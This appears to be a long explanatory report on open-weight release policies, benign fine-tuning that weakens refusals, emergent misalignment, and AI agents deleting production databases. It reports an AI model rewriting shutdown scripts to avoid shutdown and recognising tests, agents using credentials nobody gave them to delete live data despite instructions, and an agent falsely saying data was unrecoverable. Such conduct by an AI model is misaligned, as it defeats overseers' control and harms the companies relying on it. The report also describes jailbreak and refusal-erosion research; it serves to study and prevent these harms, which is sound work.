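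TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot published the weights under a custom licence. K3 was far behind the best closed models and only moderately ahead of an open one, so the test results do not make that decision negligent. The order of testing and release is more worrying. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and AISI planned to run its fuller set of cyber tests on K3 once the weights were public, when a bad result could no longer have prevented the release. Neither institute had the power to make Moonshot delay the release. The July assessment did not cover biological weapons.

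Z.ai was more careful with its next model, GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The caution was justified, because only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better among the models that Z.ai tested on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai published the weights after the two weeks. The delay gave defenders some warning, but a test can prevent harm from a release only if some result would lead the company to cancel or change the release.

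### DeepSeek's release rule

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, published a summary of its policy on systemic risk, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek will approve weights separately from its hosted service, so a model that is safe enough for its website will not automatically be available to download. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that staff must test every candidate for open release without the filters used in the hosted version. This is the right test because people who download the weights will have the model without those filters.

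The policy puts a model in one of three tiers for each area of risk, by comparing it with models that already exist:

| Tier | The model's ability in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the best open-weight model, but below the best closed ones | An analysis of how close the model comes to DeepSeek's "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
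| L3 | Level with or above the best closed models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

If DeepSeek had made Kimi K3 and applied this rule in July, K3 would have been L2 for cyberattacks, because it was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 and worse than the American models. DeepSeek would have had to analyse the red lines, reduce the risk, consider releasing the model in phases and persuade the committee to approve it. K3 might still have passed.

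Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the dangerous capabilities of DeepSeek's own model were below those of the best open-weight models in every area tested, which would make it L1 in all of them. But the assessment also found weaknesses that this comparison doesn't cover. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Jailbreaks adapted to the model lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.

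DeepSeek commissioned this evaluation, but had no veto over the findings and agreed the fee in advance. A better reason for caution is that the model often seemed to recognise the shutdown tests as tests, so it could behave differently in real use. Even so, Concordia AI is right that a less capable model can be riskier to release than a more capable one with stronger safeguards. The L1 tier itself does not catch such problems, but DeepSeek's standard assessment for L1 models may, since it includes tests without guardrails.

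### How the baseline can drift

DeepSeek's tiers are based on marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people can already do. If a criminal can already download a better hacking model, withholding a worse one protects almost nobody. The Hand formula supports this reasoning, because a developer has little duty to withhold a model if a comparable one is already public and withholding it would barely reduce the probability of harm.

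This reasoning becomes a problem when developers apply it one after another, because each release changes the baseline for the next. Suppose ExploitBench alone decided the tier for cyberattacks. In early July 2026, a model that scored 31% would have been L2, because the best open-weight model scored 24%. Once Moonshot had published K3, which scored 32%, the same model would have been L1. DeepSeek could then have published it without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, even though it was just as good at hacking as before.

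Small increases in risk can add up to a total that nobody would have accepted at once. If a committee approves any release that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, 20 such releases can add two percentage points. The increases can also come from different companies. A careless developer that publishes a powerful model without testing it raises the baseline for every developer that uses a rule like DeepSeek's. This makes the unilateralist's curse worse, because the least cautious developer releases its own model and also lowers the standard for the others.

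The threshold for the top tier, L3, also rises as closed models improve. A model with the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol would have been L3 in July, when Sol was among the best closed models. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so one with Sol's skills would now probably be L2. Open-weight developers are usually months behind, so they could keep publishing increasingly dangerous models that rarely reach L3.

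DeepSeek's red lines could stop this drift if they describe fixed levels of danger and the company doesn't move them. But DeepSeek requires the red-line analysis only from L2 upwards, and the drift happens at L1. Requiring at least a brief analysis for every model would close this gap. It would also catch a model that scores below its rivals on benchmarks but is cheaper to run or easier to strip of its refusals, which could matter more to a criminal than a few points on ExploitBench.

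The policy also depends heavily on DeepSeek's own judgement. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that the policy sets no fixed numerical limits and does not commit the company to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin. The ethics committee has at least seven members, from teams including management and product. It may invite outside experts but does not have to, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. However, the people who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release, a separation many companies lack.

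DeepSeek has also promised that future model cards will state which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish. If these statements include results, they will begin to fill the gap that SemiAnalysis found. If they only confirm that an evaluation took place, they will raise the 75% figure but not the 3.6% figure.

### The case for openness

Open weights have large benefits, some of which are lost when a rule delays or prevents a release. Researchers can study a model's internal workings and test whether its safeguards still work after further training, which they usually cannot do through a company's website. A hospital can run the model without sending patients' records to anyone else. A university in a poor country can adapt the model to a local language without paying an American company for every request or worrying that the company will cut off access.

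Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used one to investigate the July break-in because commercial models refused to help. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, according to a disclosure site that Axios described in August 2026. But attackers have the same tools. That same month, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

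These benefits are a strong argument against banning open weights but a much weaker one against testing models before release. Z.ai's evaluation of GLM-5.3 delayed the download by two weeks. A researcher in Nairobi loses little by waiting that long for a model that will be available indefinitely, and gains a great deal if it comes with test results.

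## Fine-tuning that weakens safeguards by accident

Safety tests cover a model only as its developer released it. Many people who download a model fine-tune it on their own data to make it better at a particular job. This can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new data are entirely harmless. The person fine-tuning it may not notice, because the model still does the job.

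### The 2023 experiment

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made the problem widely known with an experiment in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on popular public datasets. Two of these, Alpaca and Dolly, consist of everyday instructions with helpful answers. The third, LLaVA-Instruct, is for training models to answer questions about pictures.

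Before and after the training, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibited. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that received a 5.

| Model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
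| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Training in larger, less stable steps generally weakened safeguards more, so careless settings can add to the problem. But the Llama results in the table come from Meta's recommended settings, so a fine-tuner who followed the official instructions would still have ended up with a less safe model. Safeguards also weakened unevenly, and requests about malware and fraud were among those most likely to get through afterwards.

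Newer models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five harmless datasets. In 84 of the versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, originally complied with 0.7% of these requests, but with between 34% and 59% after light training on everyday or coding instructions.

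The type of data made a large difference. In the main experiment, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 versions that used it, Dolly in 18 of 21, and a set of coding instructions in 15 of 21. Medical exam questions and school maths problems mostly left refusals intact, but the maths problems weakened one model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. Runs that differed only in their random seed ended up as much as 26 points apart, so a fine-tuner cannot rely on the same recipe to reproduce someone else's good result.

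### Why harmless data erodes refusals

The oldest explanation is forgetting. Training adjusts a model's parameters to fit the new examples, and if none of them involves a harmful request, nothing stops the adjustments from overwriting what the model had learned about such requests. Qi and colleagues suggested this as a possible cause but did not test it.

Cao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. They trained the probes on each original model, then applied them to its fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions. Slightly later, at the last position before the answer begins, the probes typically missed 39% of harmful requests in the versions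 with weakened refusals. Probes can't establish whether a model uses the information they detect, but these results are strong evidence that fine-tuning had not erased the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. Training on only 100 harmless examples raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. A few safety examples then restored the refusals, which suggests the model did not have to relearn what was harmful. Guo and colleagues also halved the success rate of harmful requests by starting each answer with refusal-like words, but this is weaker evidence because such an opening might make a model refuse almost anything.

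A second explanation, argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), is that standard safety training mostly changes the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer. This can be enough because a chat model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Once an answer starts with "I can't", a refusal follows naturally. Fine-tuning on helpful answers then trains the model to open helpfully, and little in the rest of the answer steers it back to a refusal. This fits the probe results well, because the change appeared just where the model is about to choose its first word.

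If this explanation is right, labs could reduce the problem before release. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a way of ordering safety training that suppresses harmful text much further into the answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its measure of suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 under standard training. If this effect survives later fine-tuning, it would protect every developer who fine-tunes the model without thinking about safety.

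The third explanation is that some harmless examples push the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as harmful ones. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) picked out such examples from ordinary datasets and found that training on them damaged safety. But this similarity cannot fully explain the damage. When Guo and colleagues compared examples that conflicted most with safety, examples that conflicted least and examples chosen at random, all three did similar damage.

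### Which examples do the damage

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposed that a training example's effect on safeguards depends less on its content than on the change it makes to the model's behavior. Chat models sometimes refuse harmless questions because the wording sounds dangerous. Training a model on helpful answers to such questions teaches it to answer where it would have refused, and it may then answer harmful requests too.

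Researchers fine-tuned three recent models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and a judge scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.13 after training on ordinary harmless data, 2.82 after training on harmless questions that it tended to refuse, and 4.64 after training on openly harmful material. An automatic content check flagged none of the questions or answers in the training data that led to the 2.82 score. In a further test that kept the training answers identical, the score rose from 1.07 to 2.03 as the share of questions the model initially refused rose from 6% to 88%, but each level was run only once.

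The researchers wrote these questions to provoke refusals, so the experiment shows that the effect exists but doesn't measure how often it happens by accident. A poison control centre or a security company could plausibly have many such questions in its records. But in a test that varied the share of these questions in the training data, most of the harm appeared only above 70%, and few ordinary datasets would come close to that.

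Fine-tuning on ordinary data barely affected Llama-3.1-8B in this study, but similar data made the same model comply with at least a third of harmful requests in Cao and colleagues' experiment. One study used a cleaned version of Alpaca and the other used the original, their training settings and scoring also differed, and it is not clear which of these differences matters. A fine-tuner therefore can't infer from published results that a particular model is safe, and has to test the finished model.

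Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tried to measure the risk of each training example. They first made a safer copy and a more harmful copy of a model. The differences between these copies and the original give two directions, one towards safety and one towards danger. The risk score of an example z is

R(z) = Σ (u · d − u · s)

where u is the change that one training step on z would make to one part of the model, scaled to a standard length, d is the danger direction for that part, and s is its safety direction. The sum runs over all the parts that the fine-tuning adjusts. A high score means that the example pushes the model more towards the harmful copy than towards the safe one.

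They also tracked Qwen3-8B while it trained on 5,000 examples from Dolly. Its parameters moved steadily in the danger direction, but at first its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1, even though the parameters were moving more slowly by then. Someone who tested the model early in training would have been falsely reassured. The method is too elaborate for most small fine-tuners, who would have to build a harmful copy of their model to use it. However, the method's scores carried over well between models, so a large lab could score popular datasets once and publish the results.

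### Quality can improve while safety falls

A developer who fine-tunes an image generator could easily fail to notice that its safeguards have weakened. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) took 11 versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image model, each protected by a different method for stopping it from producing things like nudity and violence. They fine-tuned each version on ordinary captioned photographs. Image quality improved in all 11, and none became worse at following prompts, so a developer who looked only at those measures would have judged every run a success.

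They measured how well safety survived with a robustness score:

R = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

where Δ is the increase in harmfulness after fine-tuning. A score of 0.5 means no change, and a lower score means that the model became less safe. Four of the 11 versions fell below 0.5 after training on the ordinary photographs, and seven did when the captions were in Arabic.

The size of the loss is less certain. The lowest score with ordinary photographs was 0.149. If harmfulness is measured from 0 to 100 here, as it is in the benchmark's separate safety score, this very low score corresponds to an increase in harmfulness of only about 1.7 points. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that a loss can go unnoticed than that the loss is large.

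### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they named emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as arguing that AI should enslave humans. The effect largely vanished when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a security class. A likely explanation is that secretly sabotaging someone's code fits a malicious character, and training the model to do it strengthened that character as a whole.

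Betley and colleagues chose the flawed code deliberately, but a company could do something similar by accident if it trained a coding assistant on years of its own unreviewed software. The effect would probably be weaker, because most of that code would be sound. Testing whether the model refuses harmful requests would not reveal the problem, since the bad answers come in response to innocent questions.

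A short list of innocent questions might not reveal it either. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven, so a model may answer some questions badly and others normally. The paper also reports that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Testers might be able to use this to choose the questions most likely to expose a problem.

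### A survey of 2,688 derivative models

Few people who publish fine-tuned models mention safety. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, collected 2,688 models on Hugging Face that others had derived from four small base models. They kept the 1,298 whose model cards contained relevant keywords and had a language model read those cards. Only 147 cards documented any safety aim or measure, which is 11% of the cards kept and about 5% of all the models collected. Even this count may be too high, because in the sample they went on to test, a card counted if it announced that the model's refusals had been removed on purpose.

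Han and Takahashi then scored the safety of 12 of these models from 0 to 100. The eight from Meta's Llama family averaged 4.9 points lower than the official chat version, while the four from Alibaba's Qwen family averaged 0.7 points higher. The researchers picked the models by hand and included some that were unsafe by design, so these averages are weak evidence of how much safety fine-tuning removes by accident.

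In the individual results, neither a model's purpose nor the safety information on its model card reliably indicated how its safeguards had changed. Sushi-Coder, a Qwen model for programming contests whose card doesn't mention safety, lost 13 points on safety and 16 on resisting requests to help with cyberattacks. A Llama model fine-tuned on a content-safety dataset lost 14 points on safety, while another fine-tuned on general instructions gained 6.

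### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 500 such examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-response rate after training was 19.7% instead of 31.8%. That was still well above the 5.5% rate before fine-tuning, and adding 1,000 examples worked no better. The researchers did not measure whether the added examples made the model less useful.

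*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tests a model after fine-tuning. If the model fails, the method estimates how much each training example reduced the model's tendency to refuse, removes the worst examples and trains the model again. In experiments that mixed useful data with harmful data, harmful requests succeeded less than 6% of the time, and the models remained good at their tasks. The main drawback is the extra computing time. Scoring the examples takes about as long as one pass through the data, so a job that needed three passes would need about seven if the model failed the first test: three for the original training, one for scoring and three for retraining. If no version is both safe and useful enough, the method rejects the job and the customer receives no model.

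Han and Takahashi's repair, the Safety Direction Adapter, requires no further training. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the original chat model and take the average difference between its internal states on the two sets, which gives a direction associated with safety. They turn this direction into a small change to the parameters that anyone can add to a fine-tuned descendant of that model and later remove. Finding the direction takes a minute or two on a single graphics processor. They compared the adapter with two earlier repairs, RESTA, which also changes the parameters, and SafetyLock, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs.

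| Repair | Models repaired | Safety | Avoiding needless refusals | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Direction Adapter | Eight small Llama models | +8.5 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| RESTA | The same eight | +5.9 | +1.6 | −0.5 |
| SafetyLock | The same eight | +5.8 | −13.8 | −6.2 |
| Safety Direction Adapter | Four larger Qwen models | +5.6 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

The figures are changes in points out of 100, and a plus sign is always an improvement. The adapter more than made up for the average safety loss in the small Llama models. It seemed to have no effect on their general ability, but this means little because they scored only about 7 out of 100 to begin with. The side effects were clearer in the larger Qwen models, which had a noticeable rise in needless refusals and lost some ability. All these numbers are approximate, since the three language models that judged the answers all agreed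 on only 22% of them.

Some repairs use a second, safer model to guide the fine-tuned one while it writes. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, found that one such method cut a maths model's accuracy from 79% to 28%, mostly because the second model kept it writing after it had reached the right answer. Their alternative, CREST, adjusts the fine-tuned model's internal state and lets that model determine when to stop. They report safety gains of up to 22.2% with no loss of specialist skill. CREST still uses a second model for every request, which adds to running costs.

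### Can a small fine-tuner be blamed?

Most people would not expect fine-tuning a model on maths problems or cooking instructions to make it more willing to help with fraud. In early 2023, a fine-tuner who failed to anticipate this would have been blameless. Qi and colleagues published their results that October, but they had told OpenAI beforehand, so the company lost that excuse before the public did.

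Qi and colleagues also thought it unclear who, if anyone, would be liable under the law at the time, and suggested that the fine-tuning might break the causal link to the original developer. They argued that a company fine-tuning a model to tutor schoolchildren, for example, should not rely on the original model's safety and "must make the same safety investment". That asks too much if it means matching what Meta or OpenAI spends. Reasonable care requires the company to check whether the safeguards still work, and to repair them or withhold the model if they don't.

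Checking whether fine-tuning has weakened a model's safeguards is cheap. Suppose it costs $500 in computing and staff time to run a few hundred harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and read the worst answers. Suppose also that the harm to be avoided is $100,000, and that fine-tuning weakens refusals 60% of the time, roughly the share in Cao and colleagues' experiment. Under the Hand formula, a company that would act on a bad result should run the test if a weakened model has more than a 1-in-120 chance of causing that harm, because 0.6 × 1/120 × $100,000 is $500. A tutoring app with thousands of teenage users probably exceeds that threshold, while a private tool that sorts invoices almost certainly doesn't.

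Inexperience is a weak defence. An English court held in 1971 that a learner driver owes the same care as a competent one. It also wouldn't help a developer much to show that other fine-tuners don't test, which Han and Takahashi's survey suggests is true.

Developers still differ in how much they know about this danger. By late 2026, a business that sells fine-tuned models to the public should know about it, and retesting is probably already part of its standard of care. A hobbyist who follows an online tutorial may never have read a research paper about it. Labs could warn hobbyists by adding a sentence to the model card and the fine-tuning instructions that tells people to repeat the safety tests after training. A hobbyist who had received that warning would find it hard to argue that the loss of safeguards was unforeseeable.

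How much harm this could cause depends on what the model can do. Most of the models in these experiments are small, and someone determined to cause damage can already find models without refusals, so one more accidental case adds little. The danger is greater with fine-tuning services for the most capable closed models, where refusals limit access to abilities that downloadable models lack. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model, and fine-tuning it on harmless customer data would have unintentionally weakened its refusals.

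The company that runs such a service is also best placed to prevent the loss of safeguards. It knows about the problem, has the original test results and controls the fine-tuned model until it hands over access. If it automatically repeated the safety tests after every job and withheld any model that failed, customers would not need to know about the danger.

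## Companies that give agents too much access

Companies that deploy an agent decide what it can access. An agent whose safeguards all work can still destroy a company's records if it has a password that lets it delete them. Refusal training does little to prevent such accidents, because engineers often have good reasons to delete a database. In 2025 and 2026, several agents deleted important data that nobody had asked them to delete.

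### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS is a start-up whose software helps car rental companies manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* entry records that on 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers relied on. The founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

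The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, where changes are tested, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had given the agent a credential for this, so it looked for one and found a token, which works as a password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent one delete command to Railway's API, the interface programs use to control its services, which did not ask for confirmation. The volume held the live database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

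When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only staging. This is plausible but weak evidence, because a model writes such an explanation afterward and may have no reliable record of why it acted.

Published accounts agree on most of this sequence, but they differ on what the token allowed, where the backups were and how much PocketOS recovered.

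Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could also delete volumes. Crane also wrote that Railway offered no tokens with limited powers. Railway disputes this. Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but that PocketOS's token covered its whole account. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway had not made the choice obvious. Both versions may be partly right, because the limits Railway describes control where a token works, not which actions it can perform. A token limited to PocketOS's live environment might still have been able to delete the database there.

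Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, so Crane believed the backups were gone. The most recent copy PocketOS could find was three months old. But Railway also keeps "disaster backups" for every customer at another site, and the deletion did not destroy those.

Crane wrote the post before learning this. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, stepped in on Sunday evening and restored the data within an hour, but that a three-month gap remained. Railway says the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire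 database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Euronews (2026) also describes the rental companies' loss of access as temporary. The reported gap probably comes from Crane's first post.

### Dividing the fault

Railway probably deserves the most blame. Anyone who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway extended the delay to the API within days of the accident, so the precaution took little work. The danger was also foreseeable. According to Crane, Railway had advertised a way to connect agents to its service the day before the accident. Cooper's first response was that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that Railway had tests for this.

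Railway's defence is that its API carried out any command that came with a valid token, as customers' automated scripts had always relied on it to do. That design was reasonable when people wrote every script, but less so once agents were sending commands, and Abdelwahab acknowledges that what an agent does is only loosely connected to what someone asked it to do. Delaying permanent deletion would also have caused little trouble for the scripts, since few of them need a disk to become unrecoverable immediately.

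PocketOS made two mistakes. It left a powerful token where the agent could read it, and it kept no recent copy of its data outside Railway. Crane says nobody at PocketOS would have stored the token if they had known what it could do. This is a fair excuse, given what Railway conceded, although even a token that could only remove domains might have taken customers' websites offline. PocketOS has less excuse for not keeping a recent copy, because Railway's documentation warned about the backups.

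Suppose a daily copy with another provider would have cost $240 a year, and permanently losing three months of bookings would have cost PocketOS and its customers $200,000. Under the Hand formula, PocketOS had a duty to pay for the copy if the copy would have cut the yearly chance of that loss by more than 1 in 833. The risk was probably higher than that even before PocketOS used agents, because people also delete databases by mistake.

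Crane also argues that PocketOS followed vendors' advice by paying for a leading model and writing explicit safety rules. The agent later quoted two of these rules. It admitted breaking the first, which told it never to guess. The second prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, but the agent had sent its command to Railway. Nobody can list every destructive command in advance, and a model may not follow the rules it is given. Crane rightly concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

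Cursor had advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying live systems. But in December 2025 a member of its team had already acknowledged a "critical bug" in a restricted mode, after an agent deleted files even though the user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". Cursor could have made its agent wait for a person's approval before sending any delete command to an outside service, which would have taken a programmer a few seconds. Crane does not mention whether PocketOS had allowed the agent to run commands without asking. If it had, PocketOS would deserve more of the blame and Cursor less.

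The case against Anthropic is the weakest. It could not see PocketOS's token, and no lab can test its model with every customer's tools. But a lab can test whether a model tends to look for credentials nobody gave it, and can train it not to. OpenAI's agents did something similar on a much larger scale when they broke into Hugging Face three months later. Training can probably reduce this behaviour but not eliminate it. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less often than the older Opus 5, but still cheated in some runs. Even a 1% rate would cause frequent accidents if thousands of companies used the model every day.

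Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had responded publicly by the time Railway restored the data, according to Tom's Hardware. Crane left the model's share of the responsibility for a later post.

### Replit and other deletions

Railway and Cursor could have learned from an accident at Replit nine months earlier. Replit sells an agent that builds apps, and it also hosts them. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing the agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. The agent told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he restored them anyway. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. The damage was modest. The app was a demonstration and Lemkin lost about 100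 hours of work, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

The two accidents had similar causes:

| Weakness | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad permissions | The agent could change the live database | The token covered the whole account |
| No separation of test and live systems | One database served for previews, testing and live use | The environments were separate, but the token worked in both |
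| No confirmation before an irreversible act | The code freeze was only an instruction | The API deleted the volume at once |
| Backups within the agent's reach | No, a backup survived | The customer's own backups were, but the host's were not |

In both cases the data survived because the host had a copy that the agent did not destroy.

TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes a similar accident at DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to build a new website on the same infrastructure as the course platform, and the agent deleted the platform's entire database. In a smaller accident, a law professor lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes after asking Claude to renumber some pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with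 renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

Not every such story is true. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* cited unnamed sources who said that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, after the production company, Mastiff, gave the agent access to its server. The story spread quickly, including in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026). *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) and *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) then reported that the broadcaster, TV4, had investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to start again, and the premiere moved from 22 November to 2027.

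TV4 is not a neutral source on its own programme, but a named executive reporting the result of an investigation is more credible than anonymous sources. If TV4 is right, an agent did not cause the incident. The incident still supports the case for working backups, which protect against careless employees as well as agents.

### What the vendors changed

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", and the company began separating test databases from live ones that same weekend. NDTV reported that Masad also offered Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit promised a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything. It now also gives the agent a read-only copy of the live database, so a mistaken command sent there cannot change the original. Replit could make these changes on its own because it supplied both the agent and the database.

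Four companies were involved in the PocketOS incident, and only Railway is known to have changed its product in response. It now delays both deletions through the API and the deletion of backups, and it has promised to make clearer how much access each token gives. It also recommends another way to connect agents, which uses short-lived credentials and lets customers choose which projects an agent can reach.

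In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a customer, sungkhum, asked what Railway would do about the weaknesses, and people in the thread wished for keys with narrower permissions. Crane had asked for tokens limited to particular operations, which would have prevented the domain token from deleting anything, but Railway's announcement did not include such tokens. The 48-hour delay protects a customer who notices the loss in time, but a small company might not notice that an agent had deleted an archive the company rarely opens.

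### What agent developers disclose

These accidents became public because somebody complained about them, so they cannot show how common such mistakes are. The broadest evidence on agent developers' precautions comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agents: 12 chat applications, 5 agents that operate a web browser and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues found 95 candidates with the help of AI search tools. They kept those that could act with little supervision, do many kinds of task and work without special programming, and that had either attracted wide public interest or come from a major developer.

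Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, using only public information and running no tests of their own. The developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% replied, and only four gave substantive comments. The results describe the agents as of 31 December 2025.

The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* adds that developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers of the others might have published tests of the underlying model, but those tests provide little evidence of how the model behaves when it has an access token and can delete data.

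The Index also found that only nine agents had documentation describing a sandbox or similar isolation, and nine had no documented guardrails. Four agents that can run by themselves had no documented way to stop them. Business platforms often left guardrails to the customer. HubSpot's, for example, requires approval for an agent's actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. Staufer and colleagues point out that the companies running such platforms cannot anticipate every use of their agents, and that their customers cannot inspect the model. PocketOS, Cursor and Railway had the same difficulty, since each knew only part of what the agent could do.

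Like SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese models, the Index measures disclosure, not testing. A company that discloses a lot may still sell an agent that makes serious mistakes. Claude Code, the only agent with public information in all eight of the Index's safety fields, deleted DataTalks.Club's database. But a customer cannot rely on tests it has never seen, so a deployer who finds no safety results should limit the agent's access as if nobody had tested it.

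Much less is known about the deployers themselves. Staufer and colleagues cite a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in which 62% of respondents from 1,993 companies said in mid-2025 that their organizations were at least experimenting with agents. The figure doesn't show how many of those agents can delete a live database. Many published surveys on agents' permissions come from companies that sell tools for controlling agents and benefit from alarming answers. A more trustworthy survey would pick companies at random and check the permissions on their systems instead of relying on a questionnaire, which deployers can answer wrongly, as Crane would have about the domain token.

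### What would make the same mistake catastrophic

PocketOS's customers got through the weekend because a rental company can hand over a car after checking an email. A similar mistake would be far more dangerous if it caused harm before anyone could fix it. Railway needed about two days to restore the database. If a hospital lost its medication records for that long, patients could die from missed or doubled doses before the records were restored. An agent that changed the settings of a power grid or a payment system could also do damage that restoring a backup would not undo.

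Hospitals and grid operators prepare for failures by keeping paper procedures and manual controls, and many separate their most important equipment from office networks. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would therefore have to reach that equipment or disable a system whose work staff could not do by hand for long. These precautions make it unlikely that a single deletion would be catastrophic, but they work less well if many organizations fail at once, as in the CrowdStrike outage.

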